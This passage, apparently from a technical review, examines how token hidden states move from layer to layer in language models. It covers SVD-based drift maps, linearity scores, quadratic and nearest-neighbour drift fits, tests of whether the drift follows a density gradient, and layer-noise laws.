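A single irregular point rules out a manifold in the strict sense, but only about one token in a thousand is irregular. The researchers note that passing the test does not show that a token is regular, and that a rejection could come from a smooth but sharply curved region. They chose the range of distances for the test by inspecting plots of sample tokens.

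The dimension estimates are less dependable than the rejections. For Llemma 7B, the median estimate was 10.5 in the first paper, while in the second it was 11 at larger distances and 4,096, the full width of the model, at small ones. *A Hub of Short Rows Inflates Intrinsic Dimension Estimation of Token Embeddings* (2026) attributes inflated estimates to a group of unusually short embedding vectors.

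It is less clear whether any of this holds in later layers. The first paper argues that transformer blocks must preserve these dimensions because the blocks are continuous functions, but continuity alone does not guarantee this, since a continuous function can flatten a solid into a sheet.

The second paper's theorem gives conditions under which irregularities in the input survive in the output. Let w be the number of input tokens, ℓ the width of the model, d the dimension of a smooth space that contains the embeddings, and m the number of output tokens collected. For almost all transformers, the irregularities survive if 2wd/ℓ < m ≤ w. For the 768-wide GPT-2 and a 50-token chunk, the lower estimate of d, 14, requires at least two output tokens. The higher estimate, 389, requires at least 51, which is more than the chunk contains. The last-token state that Sarfati and colleagues study determines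 only one output token, so the theorem doesn't apply to it. Irregularities could still survive there, because the conditions are sufficient but not necessary.

The low local dimensions in the middle layers also do not show that the cloud is regular, because TwoNN returns a number for any cloud, regular or not. *Advancing mathematics research with generative AI* (2025) summarises related work as showing that the layers preserve the irregularities, and links them to words with several meanings.

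Robinson, Dey and Chiang expect their result to undermine explanations that treat language models as dynamical systems, many of which assume a manifold. Sarfati and colleagues' equation does not depend on that assumption. Its drift is a matrix that acts on all 1,024 coordinates, and the matrix would be the same if the cloud of points had corners or threads. Whether the noise also stays near a few directions is a separate question. Irregularities would enlarge the fit residuals of tokens that start close together but move in very different ways. Robinson and colleagues' test works on any set of points, so researchers could run it on the hidden states after each layer and check whether the largest fit residuals occur near the irregular points.

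## Fitting the average movement from layer to layer

The drift predicts a token's position after a later layer from its position at the current layer. Sarfati and colleagues compute it from the shapes of the clouds of token positions at the two layers. Quemy fits it to the recorded step of each path, using one affine rule and two rules that allow curvature.

### Rotating and stretching the cloud

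Sarfati and colleagues predict the position τ layers after layer t as

x' = R(t+τ) Λ R(t)ᵀ x

The columns of R(t) are the singular directions of the cloud after layer t. Λ is a diagonal matrix whose i-th entry is the i-th singular value at layer t+τ divided by the i-th singular value at layer t. The product R(t)ᵀ x gives the token's coordinates along the singular directions at layer t. Λ scales each coordinate, and R(t+τ) places the results along the singular directions at layer t+τ. If the second singular value grows from 20 to 30, a token that lies 3 units along the second direction moves to 4.5 units along the new second direction.

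Describing the directions and singular values of a 1,024-dimensional cloud takes 524,800 free numbers per layer, or about 12.6 million for the 24 layers of GPT-2 medium, which has 355 million weights. These numbers determine the map between any two layers. The maps chain exactly, so going from layer 3 to 5 and then from 5 to 9 gives the same result as going directly from 3 to 9, which is convenient for deriving a continuous equation.

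This procedure does not minimise a prediction error. Sarfati and colleagues compare it to assuming that the cloud deforms like an elastic solid, in which every point keeps the same neighbours. They add that real tokens move around within the cloud, and they model this movement with the noise term.

### A perfect cloud with every token in the wrong place

Sarfati and colleagues do not discuss one consequence of the elastic-solid assumption. The derivation and example below are not from their paper and use only the definition of the SVD.

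Let M hold the hidden states of N tokens at one layer, one per column, and let M' hold the same tokens in the same order at a later layer. Write M = UΣVᵀ and M' = U'Σ'V'ᵀ. The rotate-and-stretch map is then U'Σ'Σ⁻¹Uᵀ, and applying it to the whole cloud gives

predicted cloud = U'Σ'Σ⁻¹Uᵀ · UΣVᵀ = U'Σ'Vᵀ

because UᵀU and Σ⁻¹Σ are both the identity. The true cloud is U'Σ'V'ᵀ, so the two differ only in V, which records where each token sits. V drops out of the second moments, the sums of products of pairs of coordinates over all tokens:

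(U'Σ'Vᵀ)(U'Σ'Vᵀ)ᵀ = U'Σ'²U'ᵀ = M'M'ᵀ

The predicted cloud therefore has exactly the same second moments as the true one, regardless of which token went where. Shuffling the columns of M', so that every token arrived at some other token's position, would leave U', Σ' and the map unchanged.

An example with four tokens in a plane shows how wrong the prediction can be. The tokens' singular values along the two axes are 4 and 2 before the layer and 6 and 2 after it, so the map multiplies the first coordinate by 1.5 and leaves the second unchanged.

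| Token | Position now | True next position | Predicted next position |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | (2, 1) | (−3, 1) | (3, 1) |
| B | (2, −1) | (3, 1) | (3, −1) |
| C | (−2, 1) | (−3, −1) | (−3, 1) |
| D | (−2, −1) | (3, −1) | (−3, −1) |

The predicted cloud has the same four points as the true one, but every token is at the wrong point. The squared errors add up to 80, whereas predicting the origin for all four tokens would give 40. The signs of singular directions are also arbitrary, and the example makes the natural choice of leaving both axes pointing the same way. Reversing the first axis at the later layer would put two of the tokens in the right place without changing the predicted cloud.

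The map is exact for every token only if V' = V, which means that the tokens keep their relative places. Otherwise, its error depends on the correlation c between a token's old and new coordinates along matching directions. For coordinates with mean zero, the error variance is 2(1 − c) times the variance of the cloud, so when c is below 0.5, predicting the centre of the cloud for every token would be more accurate.

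Under the rule x(t+1) = 0.9 x(t) + ε(t) from the first section, with the cloud at its steady variance of 1, the true drift shrinks every position by a tenth per tick. The rotate-and-stretch map predicts that every token stays where it is, because the width of the cloud does not change. Over one tick, the map's error variance is 0.20, against 0.19 for the true drift. Over ten ticks, the correlation between a token's starting and final positions falls to 0.35, and the map's error variance is 1.30, against 0.88 for the true drift.

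The predicted cloud also already has its full width, so independent noise on top of it will make it too wide.

### The classifier test

Sarfati and colleagues tested the map by training a classifier to tell true positions from predicted ones. They used a support vector machine, which looks for the flat boundary that best separates two sets of points. They trained it on 70% of the points and tested it on the other 30%, for 14 combinations of a starting layer between 12 and 18 and an arrival layer between 13 and 21. Accuracy ranged from 46% to 61%, where guessing gives 50%. They took this as confirmation that the predicted and true positions agree closely as ensembles.

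The derivation makes this result much less surprising. A flat boundary separates two clouds mainly when their means differ, and here the predicted and true clouds have nearly the same mean. The tokens all lie at a similar distance along the first singular direction, so the first columns of V and V' are both nearly constant. The other columns are perpendicular to the first, so their entries average nearly zero. The clouds also have the same second moments, so the classifier could hardly have separated them even if the tokens had traded places at random. In the four-token example, the two sets of points are identical.

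The test does support the claim about ensembles. The highest accuracies, 60% and 61%, came from predictions seven and five layers ahead, so the true and predicted clouds drift apart a little over longer distances. The four single-layer predictions scored between 46% and 49%, slightly below chance, which may be a faint sign that the map places individual tokens well. If a token's true and predicted positions are close together, one will often be in the training set and the other in the test set with the opposite label, which misleads the classifier. A direct test would measure whether each predicted position is closer to its own token's true position than to those of other tokens.

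### Least squares

An affine map predicts the next state as Ah + b, with a matrix A and a constant shift b. Least squares chooses them to minimise the sum of squared distances between predicted and true positions over the tokens. The solution is

A = (cross-covariance of next and current states) · (covariance of current states)⁻¹

and b then makes the average error zero. The cross-covariance multiplies each token's new coordinates by the same token's old ones, so unlike the rotate-and-stretch map, this fit depends on which token went where.

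In SVD notation, and without the constant, the least-squares matrix is U'Σ'(V'ᵀV)Σ⁻¹Uᵀ. The rotate-and-stretch map replaces V'ᵀV with the identity. In the four-token example, V'ᵀV is a quarter turn, and least squares gives the rule "new first coordinate = −3 × old second, new second = ½ × old first", which is exact for all four tokens. The movement is therefore linear, but the rotate-and-stretch map does not recover it because it uses only the shapes of the two token clouds.

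Least squares has a closed-form solution, which is safer to use than training a linear layer step by step. Whipp (2026), in *How Linear Is a Transformer Feed-Forward Block?*, compared the two on an early feed-forward block of GPT-2 small. After 3,000 training steps the linear layer explained about 25% of the variance of the block's output, while the exact solution explained 95%. Training was very slow because the inputs vary far more in some directions than in others. The trained layer alone would have made the block look strongly nonlinear.

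The other precaution is to score the map on tokens not used to fit it. Even if the targets are pure noise, a regression with d inputs and n tokens explains about d/n of their variance on the training data, which is half when there are only two tokens per input. Quemy scores his fits on a held-out 20% of paths.

### What a linearity score of 0.99 measures

The claim that layers are nearly linear predates both of the main studies. Razzhigaev, Mikhalchuk and colleagues (2024), in *Your Transformer is Secretly Linear*, measured it in GPT, LLaMA, OPT, BLOOM and other models and reported scores close to 0.99. They subtracted the mean from the states at two successive layers, scaled each cloud to a total size of 1, and computed

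score = 1 − (smallest possible squared error of a linear map from one cloud to the other)

This is the R² of a least-squares prediction of the next position, fitted and scored on the same tokens.

Like any R² for positions, this score can be high merely because tokens move little in one layer. Razzhigaev and colleagues noticed this problem. Their score dropped clearly when they first subtracted the previous state, and they attributed the high scores partly to how little each layer adds. Their 0.99 is good evidence that hidden states change slowly with depth, but weak evidence that the changes are linear.

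More recently, Kayal and Dashti (2026) claimed in *Decoding Transformer Dynamics via Koopman Subspaces* that states move almost linearly from layer to layer. They fitted a single linear map of rank 100 to all the layers of a model at once, separately for each of 57 exam subjects. In Qwen2.5-3B, the map explained about 99% of the variance of the next state between layers 3 and 33, 73% at the last layer and none at the first. On five of the subjects, the typical error was 19.0% of the length of the state, compared with 24.5% for predicting no change. Squaring these averages suggests that the map accounts for about 40% of the squared length of the change between layers, so most of the 99% comes from predicting that a state stays near where it was.

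A nonlinear version of the map, which used a Gaussian kernel, had an error of 64% at best, far worse than predicting no change. Kayal and Dashti also argue from this result that a linear map is sufficient, but the nonlinear fit evidently failed, so it isn't evidence either way about whether the layers are linear.

*Variance Is Not Importance* (Salfati, 2026) avoids the carry-over by scoring the step. A linear map explained about 95% of the step at every block of GPT-2 small, but in Mistral 7B it explained only 17% at the first block and 93% at the last. The Mistral numbers are rough because the map was fitted on 8,192 tokens and each state has 4,096 numbers. The percentages are shares of the steps' total squared length, so any movement that all tokens share counts as explained.

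In Quemy's data, a shift common to all tokens accounts for 76% of the squared length of the steps, in the median over transitions, and differences between the tokens' steps account for the rest. The affine map's constant b absorbs the shift completely. The rotate-and-stretch map has no constant, but it captures most of the shift through the first singular direction, which points from the origin to the middle of the cloud of tokens.

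The average shift is the same for every token, so a useful score leaves it out. Quemy's R² excludes it by measuring the share of the steps' variance around their mean that a model explains. In his 16 components, the affine map has a median R² of 0.69. Since the average shift makes up a median 76% of the steps' squared length, the affine law accounts for roughly 93% of that length (0.76 + 0.24 × 0.69), but only about 17 of those 93 percentage points concern differences between tokens. These totals are approximate because the two medians may come from different transitions.

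### Two ways to allow curvature

Quemy's quadratic drift is still a least-squares fit. With two coordinates x and y, it predicts each component of the step from 1, x, y, x², xy and y². The drift can therefore push tokens outward on one side of the token cloud and inward on the other, or push harder far from the centre than an affine map would.

His other nonlinear drift assumes no formula. It predicts the step at a position by averaging the steps of the 64 nearest training tokens, and it uses the scatter of those steps around their average as the local noise. This is the Kramers-Moyal estimator, named after the physicists Hendrik Kramers and José Moyal, whose expansion describes how a probability density changes in terms of the averages of steps, squared steps and so on. The first two terms of the expansion are the drift and diffusion terms of the Fokker-Planck equation.

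Local averaging works well only if the 64 neighbours are near. If they are spread over a large part of the cloud, averaging their steps smooths over the differences that the method should detect. In Quemy's data, the typical neighbourhood grows from 11% of the cloud's radius with 8 components to 28% with 64 components.

### The held-out contest

In 16 components, the quadratic drift predicted held-out steps better than the affine map at every transition of both Pythia models. The table gives the median R² over transitions and the number of transitions where the quadratic drift did better.

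| Components | Coefficients per predicted coordinate | 160M: affine | 160M: quadratic | Quadratic better | 410M: affine | 410M: quadratic | Quadratic better |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 45 | 0.57 | 0.73 | 12 of 12 | 0.67 | 0.76 | 24 of 24 |
| 16 | 153 | 0.69 | 0.83 | 12 of 12 | 0.76 | 0.83 | 24 of 24 |
| 32 | 561 | 0.76 | 0.84 | 12 of 12 | 0.78 | 0.85 | 24 of 24 |
| 64 | 2,145 | 0.81 | 0.85 | 12 of 12 | 0.79 | 0.79 | 9 of 24 |

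The reversal in the bottom right corner probably comes from a shortage of data. Pythia-410M has only 9,549 paths for fitting 2,145 coefficients. When Quemy cut Pythia-160M's training set to the same size, the quadratic drift also won only 4 of 12 transitions at 64 components, but it still won all 12 at 32 components.

The largest gain came at the last transition, where the recorded state includes the final normalisation, which is nonlinear by design. The quadratic drift still fitted best at all 11 other transitions of the smaller model and all 23 of the larger one. It also fitted best at all 12 transitions of Pythia-160M on about three million unaveraged positions from the Pile.

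With 16 components, the local average did better than the affine map at 11 of the 12 transitions, and the exception, from layer 8 to 9, was close (0.77 against 0.79). It did better at all 12 transitions with 8 components, but at only 5 with 32 and 1 with 64. Enlarging the neighbourhood to 256 or 1,024 tokens did not help. Quemy attributes this to the estimator failing in a sparse cloud, which seems right, since the quadratic drift won at all four component counts on the same data. He expects the local average to do better at every component count with a larger corpus, but he hasn't tested this.

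### Curvature that comes from the projection

The table also shows that the quadratic drift's advantage shrinks as the number of components grows. In Pythia-160M, the difference between the medians falls from 0.16 at 8 components to 0.04 at 64. This would happen if much of the curvature came from the coordinates that the analysis discards.

A linear layer can look nonlinear when we see only part of the state. Suppose the full state has two coordinates, x and y, and a layer applies the linear update x' = x + 0.1y. If all tokens lie on the curve y = x², someone who records only x will find x' = x + 0.1x² and correctly conclude that a quadratic rule predicts better than a linear one. If the tokens instead formed a Gaussian cloud with the same variances and no correlation between the coordinates, the average of y would be the same at every x, so the best prediction would be x plus a constant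 and a quadratic term would add nothing.

Quemy's artificial flow, which is affine in all 768 coordinates, reproduces almost all of this effect. With 16 components, the quadratic drift gains a median of 0.083 in R² over the affine map on the real flow, and 0.074 on the artificial flow applied to the same cloud. The gain is the same when each token's affine map is fitted to the other half of the tokens, so overfitting does not explain it. On a Gaussian cloud the gain is −0.002. By this measure, nearly nine tenths of the apparent curvature comes from projecting a bent cloud onto 16 coordinates.

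The quadratic drift is still useful because it predicts better when an equation has only the 16 components to predict from. But its curvature comes from the reduced description and the texts that shaped the cloud, so it is poor evidence about what the layer computes. The bent cloud could also make other properties of a fitted drift look different in the reduced space, including whether it is the gradient of a scalar function.

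### Averaged paths and single states at full width

Quemy measured nonlinearity without the projection by fitting the affine map in all 768 coordinates and then training a neural network to improve on it. For the averaged paths, the affine map alone explained 57% to 91% of the variance of the step, depending on the layer. The network explained another 0.8 to 3.3 percentage points.

A small gain could mean that there is little nonlinearity or that the network is bad at detecting it. Quemy checked this by adding an artificial nonlinear term that made up 10% of the step. The network recovered 55% of the term on the averaged paths and 62% on single states. It detected no nonlinearity at full width on a flow that is affine by construction. After Quemy corrected for the recovery rate, the median non-affine share of the step was 3.4% for averaged paths and 16.7% for 64,000 single states. The share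 for single states ranged from 2% to 25% across layers.

The correction assumes that the network learns the real nonlinearity as easily as the planted one. If the real nonlinearity is more intricate, both shares are too low. The difference between them is more reliable, and it is consistent with how averaging affects the context-dependent part of a layer. The paper's title calls the depth flow nonlinear, which is true of single states at full width. For the averaged paths, which the title describes, most of the evidence for nonlinearity comes from the reduced coordinates.

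Whipp's measurements of feed-forward blocks in three models, one of them again Pythia-160M, give an independent check on single states. He recorded each block's input and output for tens of thousands of tokens and scored the exact affine fit on held-out tokens. The score covers only the block's own output, so the old state cannot inflate it. The block's output is a fixed function of its input, so the affine map's error comes from nonlinearity, not missing context. In Pythia-160M the affine map explained between 45% and 99% of the output, with a median of about 80%. This is compatible with Quemy's 17% of the whole step, although the two shares measure different quantities.

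Whipp found no regular pattern with depth. In GPT-2 small, the affine map explained 99.6% of the third block's output but only 22% of the ninth's. GPT-2 small and Pythia-160M have very different profiles despite having the same width, depth and activation function, so the activation function does not determine the result. Whipp warns that a few output coordinates with very large variance can inflate the score. One coordinate in GPT-2 has about a hundred times the median variance. Such coordinates may also partly explain Salfati's uniform 95% in the same model, though whole layers may behave differently from feed-forward blocks.

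He then added a low-rank quadratic term to the affine map in all 768 coordinates. The median gain across 36 blocks was less than 0.01 and the largest was 0.13. Blocks with more nonlinearity did not gain more. A few products of coordinates therefore do not seem to capture a feed-forward block's nonlinearity, and Quemy's quadratic drift, which does so well in 16 components, may add little for single states at full width. The nonlinear part also matters more in some models than in others. *Half the Nonlinearity Is Wasted* (Balogh, 2026) found that replacing single feed-forward blocks with linear maps harmed the predictions of Pythia models much more than those of GPT-2.

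In Quemy's data, the affine map explains between 45% and 92% of the variance of the step for single states at full width. Quemy estimates that a nonlinear drift could recover part of the rest, about a sixth of the step in the median. The remainder comes from the context.

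## Testing whether tokens move downhill on a landscape

A fitted drift assigns an arrow to every point of the space, and describing those arrows takes thousands of coefficients. The drift would be much easier to understand if every arrow pointed down the slope of a single surface, so that tokens moved downhill at each layer. One candidate for this surface is based on token density, with crowded regions as valleys and sparse regions as ridges. Tokens would then move toward regions that are already crowded.

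The idea has some theoretical support. In the simplified attention equation of Geshkovski and colleagues, tokens gather into clusters. *FLSL* (2023), a paper on image models, describes attention as a general form of mean-shift, a clustering method that repeatedly moves each point toward a weighted average of its neighbours, and so toward higher density. Quemy writes the claim as a formula that one can test on recorded states:

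a(x) = D ∇log p(x)

Here a is the drift, p is the density of the token cloud at that layer, and ∇log p points in the direction in which p increases fastest. D is a positive-definite matrix, which can stretch a vector and turn it by less than 90 degrees. The height of the landscape is −log p.

The formula describes equilibrium, where the net flow of probability past every point is zero. In the Fokker-Planck equation, this flow is a·p − ½ s² ∂p/∂x, and setting it to zero gives a = ½ s² ∂log p/∂x. In the one-number example, the steady bell curve has ∂log p/∂x = −x and s² is 0.211, so the formula gives −0.105x, which equals the drift up to rounding. *How Does Local Landscape Geometry Evolve in Language Model Pre-Training?* (2026) applies the same zero-flow argument to a model's weights during training.

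Token clouds are not in equilibrium, because they move, turn and grow from layer to layer, so no theorem requires the formula to hold for them. One can compute −log p for any cloud, whether or not its tokens move down the slope. *Perturbation Dose Responses in Recursive LLM Loops* (2026) draws −log p landscapes from text that models generate repeatedly, but treats them only as descriptions, since their heights depend on the projection and the smoothing.

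### Slopes and whirlpools

If a flat map has the arrow (−x, −y) at every point (x, y), all the arrows point to the origin, straight down the sides of a bowl with height (x² + y²)/2. If the arrow is (−y, x), the arrows run counterclockwise around the origin. No surface slopes downhill along all of these arrows, because a walker who followed them around a circle would go downhill all the way and still end up at the starting height. Adding the two arrows at each point gives an inward spiral.

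A field that follows the slope of some surface is called a gradient, or conservative, field. *Spatial distributions of non-conservatively interacting particles* (2020) describes the non-conservative case as a form of path dependence. In two dimensions, the test for a conservative field is whether ∂a₁/∂y equals ∂a₂/∂x. A linear drift a = Bx passes only if the matrix B is symmetric. Any B is the sum of a symmetric part, ½(B + Bᵀ), and an antisymmetric part, ½(B − Bᵀ), which produces the rotation.

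*Conservativeness of untied auto-encoders* (2015) points out that a nonlinear field also has a closest gradient field in the least-squares sense. The remainder is the rotating part, which can be very small. In one example from *Finite-Particle Convergence Rates for Conservative and Non-Conservative Drifting Models* (2026), it accounts for less than 1% of the energy of a field that is not a gradient. It is therefore more useful to know how much of the drift rotates than to know only that the drift is not a gradient.

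### Comparing each step with the density gradient

Quemy estimated the direction of ∇log p at each token as the direction from the token to the average position of its 48 nearest neighbours, since more neighbours lie on the side where tokens are denser. He then took the cosine between this direction and the token's step to the next layer, which is 1 if the two agree and 0 if they are perpendicular. As a baseline, he paired each step with the estimated direction at some other token, and he subtracted the baseline cosine from the real one.

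With 16 components, the gap averaged −0.008 over the 12 transitions of Pythia-160M and ranged from −0.116 to +0.053 at single transitions. The average stayed near zero with up to 128 components, and the result was the same for Pythia-410M and for the Pile. For individual states, without averaging over occurrences, the gap was 0.05.

A method that cannot detect gradients could also give a reading of zero. To check for this, Quemy drew 25,268 points from a Gaussian cloud and moved each by one noisy step that follows the formula. The gap was about 0.90 in 16 components and 0.79 in 128. With much stronger or weaker noise, it was still at least 0.61.

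This control deals convincingly with sample size, dimension and noise, but less convincingly with the shape of the cloud. The control cloud is Gaussian, while Quemy's projection experiment indicates that the real one is bent. In a thin curved cloud, the average of a token's neighbours lies toward the inside of the bend even if the density along the curve is constant, so the estimated gradient could point the wrong way. A closer control would fit a smooth density to the real cloud, draw points from it and move them according to the formula.

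The common shift could also hide a movement toward dense regions, because it makes up most of each step. Suppose the whole cloud moves ten units to the right while each token also moves one unit toward the centre. Every step then points almost directly right, and the inward movement hardly affects the cosine. When Quemy added a shift of realistic size to the control, the control's reading fell from 0.90 to 0.42, which is still far above anything in the real data. Subtracting the average step restored the reading to 0.90. After the same subtraction, the real flow had an average gap of −0.02 and a maximum of +0.07, so the shift was not hiding such a movement.

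### A test that works for any D

The cosine can also be low when the formula holds exactly. Suppose D leaves the first coordinate alone and multiplies the second by 9. It turns a gradient of (3, 1) into a drift of (3, 9), and the cosine between them is only 0.6. A more lopsided D in 16 dimensions could bring the cosine close to zero.

The sign of the inner product avoids this problem. If g stands for ∇log p, the formula gives

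a · g = gᵀ D g > 0

for any positive-definite D, wherever g is not zero. This is simply the definition of positive-definite. The drift must therefore have a positive inner product with the density gradient at every token, and one needs no estimate of D to check it.

To reduce noise, Quemy used his local-average drift instead of each token's own step. The product was positive for 48% of the held-out tokens, and for 49% when he paired the drifts with other tokens' gradients. He also built six controls by combining three choices of D (the identity, a matrix that stretches some directions 16 times as much as others, and one that varies with position) with two noise levels. In all six, the product was positive for every token.

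At single transitions the share ranged from 37% to 57%, or from 32% to 59% without the common shift. With about 5,000 held-out tokens, chance would change the share by only one or two percentage points, so tokens probably tend somewhat away from dense regions at some layers and toward them at others. An expanding cloud would produce the tendency away from dense regions. But the formula requires a share of 100%, and no layer comes close. The cosine test still failed when the measured covariance of the fit residuals replaced D, since the average gap was −0.012.

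### A landscape that fits better

These results rule out the surface built from the token density, but tokens could still move downhill on a different one. Quemy looked for such a surface by fitting a potential that is a cubic polynomial in the 16 coordinates to the drift at each transition, after removing the common shift. The slope of a cubic polynomial is quadratic, so this is his quadratic drift with the extra condition that the drift must be the slope of a surface.

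The best potential explained 55% to 96% of the variance that the unrestricted quadratic drift explained, depending on the transition. The remaining 4% to 45% is the rotating share. For example, if the quadratic drift explained 80% of the variance and the potential explained 60%, the rotating share would be 25%.

The lower end of that recovery is weak evidence for a gradient, because even an arbitrary drift is partly a gradient. In a random 16 × 16 matrix, 136 of the 256 independent numbers belong to the symmetric part, which on average holds 53% of the sum of the squared entries. The symmetric share of Quemy's fitted linear maps is between 53% and 84%, against 50% to 54% for shuffled data. So at some transitions the linear part of the drift is no closer to a gradient than a random matrix is, but at the last transition it is much closer.

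The shares also depend on the ridge, a penalty that keeps the fitted coefficients small. Making the ridge a hundred times stronger raised the rotating share at the last transition from 4% to 19%. The transitions kept the same ranking, so the comparison between layers is more reliable than any single percentage.

Projecting to 16 components can also create rotation. Suppose the full state has coordinates x, y and w, and a layer adds w to x and x to w. This moves the state downhill on a surface with height −xw. If w always equals y in the recorded states and only x and y are kept, the layer appears to add y to x and leave y unchanged. The arrows are then (y, 0), which point right in the upper half of the map and left in the lower half, and no surface has that slope.

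Quemy measured this effect with the artificial affine flow he had used to test for curvature. In 16 components, its rotating share was 3% to 42%, nearly the same as that of the real flow. When he kept only the symmetric part of its matrices, so that it could not rotate at full width, the share was still 1% to 23%. He concludes that the rotation comes from the linear part of the layers and that the projection adds at most 23%. That seems right for the transitions with the most rotation, but where the measured share is below 23%, projection might account for all of it.

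Quemy has not identified what the fitted potential represents. He also fits a new potential at every transition, so a token can move downhill at each layer without descending throughout on any single fixed surface.

### Energies for a single prompt

A separate group of papers describes the layers themselves as steps down an energy, which seems to conflict with all this. Zimin, Polyanskiy and Rigollet (2026), in *YuriiFormer*, start from an energy defined on the tokens x₁, …, xₙ of one prompt:

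E = Σᵢⱼ exp(xᵢ · xⱼ)

With a suitable measure of distance, the gradient of E with respect to one token is the attention-weighted average of all the tokens. A real attention layer takes a modified gradient step, because it uses learned matrices to compare tokens and multiplies the average by another learned matrix, the value matrix. A feed-forward layer also takes a modified gradient step, but on an energy that treats each token separately.

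The value matrix can turn attraction into repulsion, and it differs between layers. Zimin and colleagues therefore do not claim that a transformer minimises or maximises any fixed energy, and they regard optimisation algorithms as "design analogies rather than literal solvers". Adding momentum, a standard way to speed up gradient descent, lowered the validation loss of their 24-layer model from 2.764 to 2.707. Part of that gain may come from the momentum version's extra embedding tables, which add 51.5 million parameters to the other 353.6 million. Either way, the result concerns model design and is not evidence that an ordinary model descends an energy.

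Xu, Couturier and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting Transformer Layer Parameterization Through Causal Energy Minimization*, work out when a layer's update is exactly a gradient step. Attention must share one matrix between keys and values, and one between queries and outputs. A gated feed-forward layer's output matrix must be the transpose of one of its input matrices. Standard models such as GPT-2 and Pythia do not meet these conditions. In models with up to a few hundred million parameters, those with tied attention matrices performed nearly as well as ordinary ones while using about half the attention parameters, so imposing the conditions may not hurt performance much.

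Next-word training may also work against a symmetric energy like E, in which tokens i and j affect each other equally. *The underlying structures of self-attention* (2025) shows mathematically that training on text in both directions makes the matrix that compares tokens more symmetric, whereas next-word training favours some of its columns over others.

The formula a = D ∇log p can be nearly exact for attention if p is a different density. In the idealised language model of *Emergence of the transformer architecture as the score of entropic laws*, one attention head gives the gradient of the log-density of the next token, up to a scale factor and a projection onto the sphere. That density covers the possible next tokens after one particular context, while Quemy's covers the whole vocabulary, averaged over thousands of articles. A layer could therefore push a token toward likely continuations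 of its own context without pushing it toward regions where Quemy's density is high.

Averaging over prompts can also destroy a gradient. Suppose each context c has its own energy E_c and every layer descends it exactly. The average movement at position x is then

a(x) = − Σ_c P(c | x) ∇E_c(x)

where P(c | x) is the probability that a token found at x has context c. If this probability were the same everywhere, a would be the slope of the average energy. In a real cloud it changes with position. Say one context pushes tokens to the right with constant strength, another does not push them at all, and the first is more common higher up on the map. The average push then points right and grows with height, so it no longer follows any surface. A rotating drift across the vocabulary is therefore compatible with an exact energy for each prompt.

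### Rotation inside single layers

Measurements on individual layers also show rotation. In *Dynamics of the Transformer Residual Stream*, Fernando and Guitchounts (2026) computed layer Jacobians in Llama 3.1 8B, OLMo 3 7B and Gemma 4 E4B. A layer's Jacobian is the matrix that describes how its output responds to a small change in its input. For a gradient field, this matrix is symmetric at every point, so its eigenvalues are all real. About 98% of the measured eigenvalues came in complex pairs, each corresponding to a plane that the layer rotates as well as stretches. This percentage is weaker evidence than it looks, because a matrix of that size with independent Gaussian entries would have about 99% complex eigenvalues.

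Their other measure, which is more informative, compares the 64 input directions to which a layer responds most strongly with the 64 directions in which its output changes most. For a symmetric matrix, the two sets coincide and the score is 1, while unrelated sets score 0.016. In Llama, the score rose from 0.04 at layer 2 to 0.70 at layer 29. Most of that rise comes from the old state, which every layer adds back unchanged. Without it, the score stayed below about 0.20 at all depths.

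Quemy cites this work to support his finding that the drift is most symmetric at the last layer. The agreement is looser than it appears, because his drift describes only the step, and the step scores below 0.20. The two studies also differ in their models, averaging and number of coordinates.

Fernando and Guitchounts also compared OLMo before and after training. The symmetry score for the middle layers fell from 0.95 to 0.65. The untrained layers are nearly symmetric because they change the state very little, so the model learns the asymmetry during training.

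Their Jacobians were computed by passing each token through the layer alone, so they do not directly test the energy accounts, in which the other tokens shape the landscape. A token on its own can attend only to itself, so its attention weight is always 1. A direct test would keep the rest of a prompt fixed, change one token's state only in the query, and check whether the Jacobian of the attention output is symmetric.

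## Modelling the movement that the average leaves unexplained

A fitted drift does not predict token positions exactly, so a simulation also needs a model of the errors. Sarfati and colleagues describe the residuals of their rotate-and-stretch map with two numbers for the whole network. Quemy fits a separate covariance matrix at each transition, and in one version lets that matrix vary with the token's position.

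### A law with two parameters

Sarfati and colleagues applied their map to all 276 pairs of an earlier and a later layer in GPT-2 medium. For each pair they computed the mean, variance and excess kurtosis of the error along each of the 1,024 coordinates, then averaged over the coordinates. Excess kurtosis measures how heavy the tails of a distribution are and is zero for a Gaussian. The means were small compared with the standard deviations, and the excess kurtosis stayed near zero outside the early layers. The logarithm of the variance rose in a straight line with the arrival layer, and they saw no correlations between coordinates. Their summary is

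w_i(t, τ) ~ N(0, α · exp(λ(t+τ))),  with α ≈ 0.64 and λ ≈ 0.18

Here w_i is the noise in coordinate i for a prediction from layer t to layer t+τ, and N(0, v) is a Gaussian with mean zero and variance v. Since e^0.18 is 1.20, the noise variance grows by about 20% a layer and the standard deviation by 9%. Between layers 2 and 24 the variance grows about fiftyfold. The variance depends only on the target layer, t+τ, so a prediction of layer 21 has the same noise variance from layer 20 as from layer 1. The researchers wanted as few parameters as possible and acknowledge that the formula ignores some variation between layers and coordinates.

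For Llama 2 7B the paper gives λ ≈ 0.27 and α ≈ −5.4. A variance can't be negative, so −5.4 must be something other than the factor in the formula. It makes sense as the intercept of the straight line that they fitted to the logarithm of the variance:

ln(variance) = −5.4 + 0.27(t+τ)

This line rises from −4.9 at layer 2 to 3.2 at layer 32. If these values are natural logarithms, they equal −2.1 and 1.4 in base ten, which roughly matches the marks from −2 to 1 on the colour scale of the paper's variance plot. The fit therefore probably uses natural logarithms and the plot base-ten ones, in which case α for Llama 2 is e^−5.4, or 0.0045.

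The GPT-2 value may have the same problem. If 0.64 is an intercept, the base-ten logarithm of the variance should run from 0.4 to 2.1. If it is a factor, the range should be 0.0 to 1.7. The marks on the GPT-2 plot go from 0.5 to 2.5, which fits the intercept better. In that case the true factor would be e^0.64, about 1.9, and the printed formula would understate the variance by a factor of three. The growth rate is the same either way.

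### Where the law fails

In GPT-2 with random weights, the error variance depended on the starting layer as well as the arrival layer, and the average excess kurtosis was between 1 and 1.5. In every trained model, the errors in the first few layers also deviated from the law.

In three of the models, the last layer deviated too. For Mistral 7B, the law holds up to layer 31, but the error at layer 32 is much larger than the law predicts. In Llama 3.2 1B and 3B, both the mean and the variance of the error deviate at the last layer. Sarfati and colleagues conjecture that fine-tuning after the main training changed the first and last layers most. This can't explain the deviation in the early layers of GPT-2, which OpenAI released without such fine-tuning. A more ordinary explanation for the last layer is that the final layers of many models move tokens much farther than the middle ones, as Lombardo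 and colleagues found in Qwen2.5 and OLMo2.

The assumption that the error has zero mean also holds less well outside GPT-2. The ratio of the error's mean to its standard deviation reaches about 0.5 for some pairs of layers in Llama 2 and about 0.8 in Mistral 7B. The rotate-and-stretch map has no constant term to correct for this offset.

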